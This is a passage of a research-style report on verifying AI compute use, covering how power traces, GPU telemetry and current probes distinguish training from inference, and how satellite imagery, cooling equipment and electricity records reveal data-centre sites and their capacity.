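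Suppose that 10,000 servers each fluctuate by about 1 kilowatt. If they rise and fall together, the site's power fluctuates by 10 megawatts. If they fluctuate independently, the typical total grows only with the square root of their number:

√10,000 × 1 kilowatt = 100 kilowatts

Power swings would also cancel out at a site that trained many small models at once. A hall running 300 of Meta's ordinary recommendation jobs, each on 64 chips and with its own timing, would draw fairly steady power even though every chip was training. The power draw from training Meta's GEM would look more like that of a language model. If its several thousand GPUs are 4,000 B200s at 750 watts and their power drops by 80%, the draw would swing by 2.4 megawatts. A whole site's power trace is therefore better evidence of how many chips share one job than of what the job is.

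### Classifying the work of a single chip

Researchers have tried for several years to identify workloads from closer measurements. Some of the early data came from the Supercloud, a research computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022) reports that its operators released data on processor and GPU utilisation, memory use, GPU temperature and file activity, along with the scheduling software's log. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) then set researchers the task of identifying AI training jobs that people had labelled by hand. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), classifiers reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, though the result may not carry over to frontier AI in commercial data centres. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reliably distinguishing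 training, inference and non-AI work as an open problem.

Three studies from 2026 have made progress on identifying computations from power, network or chip readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training, and five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. When they built it without data from one type of GPU and tested it on that type, accuracy stayed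 above 99% on ordinary workloads.

The classifier works partly because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as inference on it, due to the backward pass. Almost half of the training runs were designed to look like something else, and the classifier performed much worse on a few kinds of disguise that were not in its training data.

Even with 98% accuracy, the classifier would raise mostly false alarms at a large site where few chips are training. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of readings from chips that were not training and correctly flagged 98.9% of readings from chips that were. If an inspector checked 10,000 GPUs once and 100 of them were training, the classifier would flag about 99 of those and 303 others, so about three out of four flagged chips would be false alarms. Repeated checks would help, unless the classifier makes the same mistake about the same job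 every time.

The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so they are good evidence only if the operator cannot alter them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signs that do not depend on the chip maker's counters, such as how long certain operations take and how quickly memory responds. These indicate how heavily a GPU is being used, which is less informative than knowing whether it is training a model.

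#### A probe on the power cable

An inspector's own measuring device avoids the problem of trust. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Their design implies that 510 of the recordings were of training, so always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

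The clearest sign of training was a dip in the chip's current at the end of each step, when the software updates the parameters. The dip probably occurs because memory speed limits the update. Inference does not produce this dip because the parameters stay fixed. The probe took 10 million samples a second, but the classifier did nearly as well with only one sample in 256, so cheaper instruments might be good enough.

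Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe on an H200 to check whether a chip was running its declared workload, rather than to identify an unknown one. The operator declares what the chip will run, an inspector records the current during that workload, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current differs from the recording. The inspector needs access to the code only while making the first recording. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had proposed this kind of check because they doubted that a general classifier could withstand a state determined to evade it.

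Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of current readings. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, despite having been given no examples of training. It also detected all 188 short episodes of training inserted into permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per GPU, a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the calculation suggests that a large site would need a far lower rate or an easy way to check alarms.

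The check works only if the first recording is complete and made honestly. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time. An inspector would notice that, but some other faults in the recording left the monitor unable to detect training and gave no warning. The test also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, on one GPU.

### A language model or an advertising model?

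All three studies test whether a chip is training a model, but not what kind of model it is training. GEM, ECMWF's forecasting network and Jane Street's price models should all count as training. The body of Rahman and Tajdari's paper lists image classifiers, language models, speech recognition and image generation among its workloads, but no recommendation model. Gargiulo and Kulp used only language models for their AI recordings. No published study appears to compare a language model with a recommendation model of similar size.

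The MIT result gives some reason to think a computation could be identified from such readings, since different architectures left different traces in the Supercloud's records. Kimpson's method might also catch an operator who declared an advertising model and then trained a language model, if the two draw current differently enough. The method could detect only that the work had changed, so someone would still have to find out what the new work was.

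The flow of training data might be a better clue. The recommendation model that Zhang and colleagues measured at Meta processed about 330,000 examples a second on 128 B200s. Suppose each example takes up one kilobyte, which is probably low for a model that reads long user histories. The chips would then take in 330 megabytes a second. If the same 128 chips trained a language model with 100 billion parameters at 40% utilisation, they could process:

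128 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 / (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 190,000 tokens per second

At four bytes per token, that is less than 1 megabyte a second. Recommendation models do much less arithmetic on each piece of data than language models, so in most cases they should read data much faster. This is only a calculation, however, and models trained on video also read a great deal of data. An inspector would need access to the site's internal network to measure the traffic between storage and the accelerators.

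### Where the instruments have to go

| Place | What someone measures there | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| On the chip | Built-in counters | Training, inference or other work, if the counters are honest |
| Inside the server | Current in the GPU's power cable | The same, without relying on the operator's software |
| Between servers | Amount and timing of network traffic | Whether many chips are exchanging gradients |
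| Rack or building supply | Power, several times a second | Whether many chips are working in step |
| Substation | Power, several times a second | The same, if one job dominates the site and nothing smooths its power |
| From a distance | Heat or total electricity use | Roughly how active the site is, but not what it computes |

The readings that best identify a computation are the hardest for an outsider to get. A cloud company can read the counters on chips it rents out, so it is well placed to check what its customers are running. A foreign government would need the operator's consent or an agent inside the operator to do the same.

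Of the places in the table, the substation is the closest an outsider might get to the workload, but an ordinary electricity record from there would be too coarse to show the workload's power swings. A meter has to take more than six readings a second to follow a swing that repeats three times a second. Choukse and colleagues say that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A 15-minute interval contains at least 180 of the swings in their recording, and averaging over it would hide them all.

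Nvidia warns that sudden changes in a data centre's load can cause voltage spikes and sags for other customers on the same grid. If they are large enough, these changes might in principle let somebody with a sensitive instrument in a nearby building detect the repeating power pattern of a training run without entering the site. The range of this method is unknown, and it would fail if the operator smoothed the load.

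### Smoother power

Data-centre operators have good reasons to smooth the power draw of training jobs. Power stations and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and a load that rises and falls at one of those frequencies can make oscillations grow. Choukse and colleagues cite an incident in January 2019, when an unstable generating unit in Florida set off oscillations that stopped only after its operators took it out of service. The disturbance, of about 200 megawatts, did no serious harm, but the power draw of the largest training jobs could swing by more than that. According to Nvidia, generators can also take between one minute and 90 minutes to meet a sudden rise in demand.

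Engineers can smooth a cluster's power draw by limiting how fast each chip's power changes, keeping it from dropping too far, or putting energy storage in the racks. Nvidia built the first two methods into its GB200. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum power of 90% of each chip's normal maximum, the job used 10.5% more energy. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed the training pulses from the power trace of a region-scale cluster. Someone measuring power at the substation therefore could not have used those pulses to tell that the cluster was training.

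Power smoothing affects some measurements more than others. Energy storage in the rack makes the power drawn from the grid change gradually, but the GPUs' power draw still swings, so a probe on a GPU's power cable should still work. Smoothing inside the GPU changes the current that such a probe records, and neither probe study tested this because both used the older H200. Neither kind of smoothing changes the network traffic, because the chips still have to exchange gradients.

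### Reinforcement learning

The difference between training and inference is becoming less clear. Developers use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The model attempts many problems, software scores its answers, and a training step makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Generating the answers is inference, so much of the hardware in such a run can behave like hardware serving a chatbot, except that its load need not follow users' daily habits.

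A rough calculation shows how much of the time this can take. For each parameter, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP and training on it takes about 6. But memory often holds up generation, so suppose that the chips run at 4% utilisation while they generate and 40% while they train. The time needed per token is then proportional to:

generation: 2 / 0.04 = 50

training: 6 / 0.4 = 15

Generation would take up 77% of the chips' time, though it accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic. It would take up more of their time if the developer threw away many of the answers, and less if generation ran more efficiently.

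*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge. A reinforcement learning run still has to update the model's parameters on some chips, and a probe on those chips might detect this. The chips that generate answers also need a new copy of the parameters from time to time. An ordinary chatbot service seldom replaces its whole model, so repeated transfers of the full parameters could be a warning sign. None of the three chip studies reports a separate test of reinforcement learning at the scale of a real cluster.

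### One run across several sites

Training can also be spread over more than one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) attributes this mainly to the difficulty of getting enough power in one place, and says several AI laboratories already train across data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a much larger case, in which 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable connect sites near existing power plants with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Together, the sites could do about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about fifty times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

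In April 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect began training a reasoning model, INTELLECT-2, over the internet. The newsletter Import AI counted 18 contributors in America, Australia and Northern Europe. At 32 billion parameters, this is far from a frontier run, but the model's predecessor four months earlier had only 10 billion.

When developers split a job across several sites, each substation carries only part of the swing in power demand and each site appears to be running a smaller job, so an observer who assessed the sites separately would underestimate the job's size. The sites still have to exchange data, and frontier developers need much better connections than volunteers on the internet do. A new high-capacity link between two AI data centres would therefore be a reason to assess them together. It would not reveal what they were training, since cloud companies also connect their sites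 to copy files and distribute customers' work.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* argues that governments should still be able to track who is training frontier models, though a shift to reinforcement learning could make that harder. This shift and decentralization reinforce each other, because chips that only generate answers have less need for fast links to the rest of the training run.

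### Capping the links between chips

One response is to create a difference that inspectors can check, rather than rely on existing ones. An interconnect limit allows fast links within small groups of accelerators but only a slow connection from each group to everything else. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128 chips. A group this size can run a large language model for users, but it cannot exchange gradients with other groups fast enough to take part in a big training run. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors could enforce the limit with existing network equipment, visits and cameras, without reading the operator's code.

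Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a limit of 1 megabyte a second between their two servers. At that speed, one set of gradients for a model the size of R1 would take more than 15 days to send, and training needs a set at every step. Text, image and video generation stayed under the limit, although image generation came fairly close at 700 kilobytes a second. A training method designed to communicate less often still exceeded it. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the limit, so a real system would need a supervised exception for loading.

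The experiment used only four GPUs and did not include reinforcement learning. The monitoring software ran on the machines it was supposed to check, where the operator could have falsified its reports. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* raises the more general concern that bandwidth limits might not slow research much if developers had AI systems that could invent new algorithms quickly.

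Even if the limits held, they would separate large jobs from small ones and would not separate dangerous uses from harmless ones. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, an isolated group of 128 B200s could do:

128 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about a twenty-third of the estimate for GPT-4, so a developer could still train a modest language model inside one group. The 99% of Meta's recommendation jobs that use 128 chips or fewer would also fit, but they could continue only if the limit left room for their training data, which might need hundreds of times more than 1 megabyte a second. Neither GEM nor a climate simulation that uses all of JUPITER would fit. The owners of such machines would need exemptions, and an inspector would then have to check by other means that they were using the fast links for their declared work.

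## How small a site can satellites and electricity records reveal?

Inspectors must find a building before they can attach probes to the chips inside it. Researchers outside government have found AI sites mainly through news reports, building permits and commercial satellite photographs. Their experience suggests that a site drawing more than about 10 megawatts usually looks like a data centre to someone who examines it closely. Below that size, the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. Even a large site can go unnoticed if nobody has a reason to look there.

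### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's researchers usually hear of a site from a company announcement, a news story or someone else's database, and then look for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana, so the researchers recognised them. Searching for one site can also reveal others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, the researchers came across new Amazon and Microsoft buildings.

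Once analysts have a candidate site, they look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Cooling units are usually boxes with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof. Generators are plain boxes in a row along the building's side. An American substation is a grey slab covered with electrical equipment and cables, while a Chinese one is often inside its own building.

The cooling equipment is also the best visible guide to a site's size. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling plant has to be roughly as powerful as the computers. The researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, which they built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives the capacity of each unit. Two formulas then lead to the site's power:

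IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence for a particular site.

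Two more formulas turn power into computing capacity:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × 8-bit peak FLOP/s per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server and IT overheads together usually make up Epoch AI's general multiplier of 1.74.

### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these features, Epoch AI's model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gives the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every three gallons a minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat:

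144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this agreement confirms only the cooling capacity. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power should be between 175 and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's record of the site, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 megawatts for each building. Google may have installed spare towers, or some of the towers may cool computers without AI chips. Someone who relied on the tower count alone would estimate more than twice as much AI equipment as Epoch AI does.

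The model's results were also close to separate estimates of sites' power, such as those based on the number of chips, ranging from 77% to 118% of them. The researchers had adjusted the model to fit these same cases, so it may do worse at new sites. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that means an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 71 and 140 megawatts.

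Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the problem because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, and they later learned what the equipment was. A similar mistake that produced a plausible number would be harder to catch.

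Some sites have no obvious outdoor cooling fans for the model to count. A standard Amazon data centre is one example, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack.

For these reasons the researchers also look for other evidence. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the permit lists the number and size of the generators. Operators often buy enough generators to back up the whole site, but the largest AI sites increasingly have backup power for only part of it. For Stargate Abilene, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

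### Why the chip estimate is weaker than the power estimate

When a company does not disclose which chips a site uses, Epoch AI works out who probably owns the site, looks up which chips that company was buying at the time, and allows three months for installation. This assumption about the chips can change the result far more than any error in counting fans.

Suppose an Omaha building with 79 megawatts of IT power contained 700-watt H100s:

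79,000,000 / (700 × 1.74) ≈ 65,000 chips

Google mostly uses its own TPUs, and Epoch AI assumes that each new building gets the TPU types available when it opens. Buildings 4 and 5 are projections for land that was still empty in May 2026.

| Omaha building | Opening | IT power added | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
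| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The last building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first on the same power. The assumed mix of chips also affects comparisons between sites that are already open. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* lists the same 237 megawatts and the same four types of TPU as the three finished buildings at Omaha, but 339,000 H100-equivalents compared with Omaha's 199,000.

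Such figures can change substantially when assumptions about a site's chips change. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu, in China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Its power estimate barely moved, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch had assumed that the site held about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but now assumed a mixture that included older Ascends and about 84,000 Nvidia H20s.

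A guess about ownership can have a similar effect. In October, Epoch AI named Meta as the probable owner of a planned data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and changed the chips it expected there, which lowered the projected capacity from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Sales records sometimes give researchers good evidence of who owns which chips, but the photographs do not.

### Checking a builder's claims from above

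Satellite images work best for following construction at a site whose location is already known. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests this on a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each on 100,000 square metres.

Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun. A free image from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, taken the day before, supports this. Each pixel covers ten metres of ground, which was enough to show the site's outline and disturbed earth inside it. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But a sharper image from earlier that month shows bare ground where some of the foundations should have been, and the visible steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something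 else by "steel structures". Its first opening date was certainly too optimistic, since it had promised operation by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

The second case is Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis sites. The local utility had disclosed the capacities of two substations there, one of 8 megawatts and a planned one of 150. The images showed a third about as large as the second, so an observer could infer that it would also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility later announced an additional 150 megawatts of supply. Such estimates can still be imprecise. Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

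Photographs also revealed gas turbines that the owner had not announced. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

Neither case tests whether satellites can find an unknown site, because both locations were public. The Colossus study also isn't independent of Epoch AI, because its author had helped to annotate Epoch AI's images. She concludes that optical images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and that even very large data centres may have buildings too generic to recognise. The images are also of limited use after a site opens, when little changes outside except the cars in the car park. Pictures taken during construction, before the roof goes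 on, may show how the racks will be arranged, which could help analysts estimate capacity.

### Is it switched on?

Small details in a sharp satellite image sometimes show that a site is running. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan can leave coloured smears. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes how analysts used such smears, along with water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside, to decide when buildings in Inner Mongolia had opened. The cooling equipment also helped them distinguish between the campus's three zones, only two of which later had enough of it for AI work.

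Thermal images provide more direct evidence. In January 2026 SatVu, which sells such images, released one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in which each pixel covers 3.5 metres. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the company's claim that heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which sections were running and which were dormant. SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, and says a future group of satellites could photograph a place up to 20 times a day.

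If these claims are right, an analyst could tell a finished but empty hall from a working one and roughly track changes in its activity. At present, the seller is the only source for them. The Federation of American Scientists still treats thermal imaging of AI data centres as a subject for future research. An analyst also couldn't tell from heat alone what kind of computing a site does. The main example was a cryptocurrency mine, whose chillers and transformers get warm for the same reasons as those at an AI site.

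### Four sizes of data centre

What an analyst can recognise depends strongly on the size of the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) covers sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. It assumes roughly 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent and examines how each site would remove its heat.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Can a satellite analyst recognise it? |
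|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Very large plant | Yes, and the owner would struggle to hide it |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Only with difficulty |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An array of large towers next to a small building is therefore a good reason to look more closely.

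Cooling towers stop being a clue at 1,000 H100-equivalents, because they make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. Sites of that size use air-cooled chillers instead, which are also common on hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

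The 10-megawatt limit also has some experimental support. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images as data centres or other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that gap, and four buildings are too few to show that it would miss every small site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often it misclassified other buildings as data centres, which matters at least as much in a search.

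An AI cluster above the limit can also go undetected by satellite. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists a 17-megawatt xAI cluster of about 11,500 H100-equivalents in an Atlanta building that xAI shares with other tenants. Analysts know about the cluster from documents, because nobody can separate its cooling from that of the rest of the building. A satellite analyst would recognise the building as a data centre but couldn't tell that it contained a large AI cluster.

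#### Efficient chips lower the limit

Megawatts are a better measure of how visible a site is than H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more computing for the same power. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, which uses Google's latest TPUs, at 293,000 H100-equivalents and 210 megawatts of IT power. At that ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 7 megawatts. Huawei's Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and needs 170 megawatts, so 10,000 there would need about 21 megawatts.

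A state that has to rely on less efficient chips needs more power for the same amount of computing, which makes its sites easier to detect. Differences in chip efficiency also make power a poor basis for comparing countries' computing capacity. Horinger has 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's.

A site near the 10-megawatt detection limit could still match GPT-4's training compute within 90 days, but could not match GPT-6 Astra's in any useful time. A site with 1,000 H100s would take about 20 months to match GPT-4's and would be much harder to find. A search that reliably finds every site above 10 megawatts would therefore detect a secret attempt to match the best models of 2026, but might miss a slow attempt to match those of 2023.

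### What an electricity meter can add

Investigators can use electricity records to look for sites that do not stand out in photographs. Data centres tend to draw large amounts of power around the clock, while offices and shops use much more by day than by night. The records are too coarse to show the fast swings in power use during a training run. They also show actual use, which is usually below a site's capacity. Epoch AI puts average consumption at the data centres it tracks at 60–80% of the maximum, so a site built for 10 megawatts might appear as a customer using 6 to 8.

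Many other customers have a steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 American cryptocurrency mines totalling 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts, well above the size at which AI sites become easy to recognise, and the largest reach 500 megawatts. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. So do large hospitals and university campuses, although their demand may vary more. At 1 megawatt, the list also includes hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. At 100 kilowatts, a data centre could go unnoticed among millions of commercial customers in the United States alone.

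Most data centres are look-alikes too, since they serve websites, banks and company records. The usual estimate comes from Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who in 2023 estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts. They gave this range a 70% chance of containing the true number, but thought it was probably too low because they lacked data on many Chinese and company-owned sites. They also estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 sites exceeded 0.1 megawatts. Bordelon, of Princeton University's library, describes a commercial database that in early 2026 covered more than 13,000 data centres of various kinds, including cryptocurrency sites.

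The number above 10 megawatts has certainly grown since 2023. A rough update can start from the 96 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database, most of which opened in 2024 or later. They have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the remaining 54% uses power at the same rate, it needs:

15.1 × 54 / 46 ≈ 18 gigawatts

If those sites average 50 megawatts each, that would mean about 350 more sites. Adding both groups to the 2023 range gives roughly 800 to 1,800 data centres above 10 megawatts. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the average size of the missing sites is a guess and some of the accelerators are in older buildings that Pilz and Heim had already counted.

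A foreign government needs the utility's cooperation to see electricity records. Those records also miss any site that generates its own power, and some large AI sites already do this for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Ten sites among a million buildings

A search for hidden sites suffers even more from false alarms than a search for chips that are training, because the targets are a smaller share of all the candidates. That share is called the base rate. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 commercial and industrial buildings, and 10 of them contain undeclared AI clusters. An image classifier finds all 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

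999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

About one flagged building in 1,000 is a real target. The classifier correctly rules out 99% of ordinary buildings but still flags about 10,000 addresses, too many for an agency to send inspectors or agents to. These figures are all assumptions, and the assumed classifier is better at finding small sites than any that researchers have demonstrated.

A second signal helps if its errors have different causes from the first's. Suppose analysts obtain electricity records for the flagged buildings and look for a steady load, and that this test also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, only 100 of the 10,000 false alarms remain. If the second test misses one of the real sites, the agency has 9 real sites on a list of 109, which is short enough to investigate one by one.

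But the errors are often related. Suppose 500 of the false alarms are cryptocurrency mines, ordinary data centres and factories with heavy cooling and a steady load. Electricity records would rule out almost all the other 9,500 but hardly any of these 500, leaving nearly 600 false alarms instead of 100. A thermal image would add even less, because a working chiller plant that misled an analyst in an ordinary photograph would also look active in a thermal one. Permits, sales records and informants are more useful as second sources because they do not depend on the cooling equipment.

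The base rate also explains why large sites are much easier to find. An agency looking only for sites above 10 megawatts might have 2,000 data centres to consider, along with some mines and factories. A 1% false-alarm rate among 2,000 candidates would give 20 false alarms, few enough for analysts to study each by hand. There would be even fewer above 100 megawatts.

### How much has open research found?

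In November 2025, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted Epoch AI's estimate that its database covered 15% of the AI computing capacity chip makers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026 Epoch AI put the share at 44%, across 86 sites. On 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because Epoch AI has to estimate the worldwide total from chip sales.

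Epoch AI tripled its coverage in a year, which is good evidence that much of the industry can be found without secret sources. The other 54% may also be visible to satellites. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It has also concentrated on the United States, although it now accepts smaller sites abroad to balance the collection. Many of the missing chips are probably in data centres below 100 megawatts that nobody has yet examined. The coverage figure measures one research group's progress, so it can't serve as a detection rate for a government searching a particular country.

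There is a strong case that the biggest campuses are easy to find. Their builders clear enough land to show up in free satellite images, and construction usually takes 18 to 30 months. A campus also needs as much power as a city, and supplying it involves utilities, contractors and often local politics. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal. The Federation of American Scientists' doubts apply mainly to an analyst who has only satellite images and no hint of where to look.

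That analyst would struggle partly because commercial images are expensive. The Federation of American Scientists puts their price at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Inner Mongolia, the region that contains Horinger, covers about 1.2 million square kilometres, so photographing it all once would cost $18 million at the lowest price and hundreds of millions at higher ones. Researchers can narrow the search by first looking for cleared land in the free images, but they then need images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a chiller.

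A government with its own satellites doesn't face these prices. It may also have informants and intercepted communications. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for a state's own ways of observing another state without its consent, and satellites are the usual example. Drones and aircraft give sharper views of a building, and from an angle, but the other state can close its airspace to them. Sensors that pick up the vibration of fans and compressors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be too close to it to be useful for searching a whole country.

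Intelligence agencies may therefore be able to find much smaller sites than open researchers can. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on a single open study and does not show what a state could detect. Deliberate concealment, however, could allow larger sites to go undetected. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but there is too little public evidence to say how likely such a site is to escape a determined search.

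## Can outsiders tell a national programme from the industry around it?

Analysts who find a large AI site still have to learn who directs the work inside it. Contracts, sales records, published papers and informants are better evidence of this than photographs. Outsiders have used such evidence to trace particular purchases and to link a few commercial systems to military work. They have been much less successful at estimating how much computing power a state directs, because most public records identify a chip's owner but not its use.

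### Four forms of national programme

A state that wants advanced AI could build its own computing centre, rent from a cloud company, share a publicly funded machine with other users, or take control of a company's chips. Each choice would probably leave different traces.

| Form | Buildings | Purchases | Staff | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated state facility | A new site, probably guarded | Large chip orders by a ministry, laboratory or front company | Recruits with security clearances | Few, unless the state wants prestige |
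| State customer in a commercial cloud | No change, or a separate secure hall | A service contract instead of a chip order | A small team at the customer, cleared staff at the cloud company | Results that may not name the machine |
| Publicly funded machine with mixed users | A well-known site | Public tenders | Ordinary researchers and perhaps a closed group | Many papers, but none from the closed group |
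| Company fleet under state direction | No change | Little change at first | Officials in the company, stricter security | Researchers publish less |

El Capitan, the American nuclear-weapons computer, is a dedicated state facility that its owner advertises. A government that preferred secrecy could leave such a machine out of the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, which relies on owners to submit their results. In June 2026 a Chinese machine, LineShine, entered the list in first place with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in double precision (TOP500, 2026). It was China's first new listing in three years (The Express Tribune, 2026). LineShine reportedly draws about 42 megawatts (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). A satellite analyst would probably have recognised a site that size as a data centre, but someone who relied on the ranking would have missed it until then.

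The US Defense Department is a well-documented state customer of commercial clouds. In December 2022 it awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle contracts worth up to $9 billion in total for cloud services at several levels of secrecy. The award was public, but outsiders cannot learn from it how many accelerators the department uses or what it computes on them. Ownership records would not help, because the cloud companies own the chips. Commercial tenants are just as hard to find in those records. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

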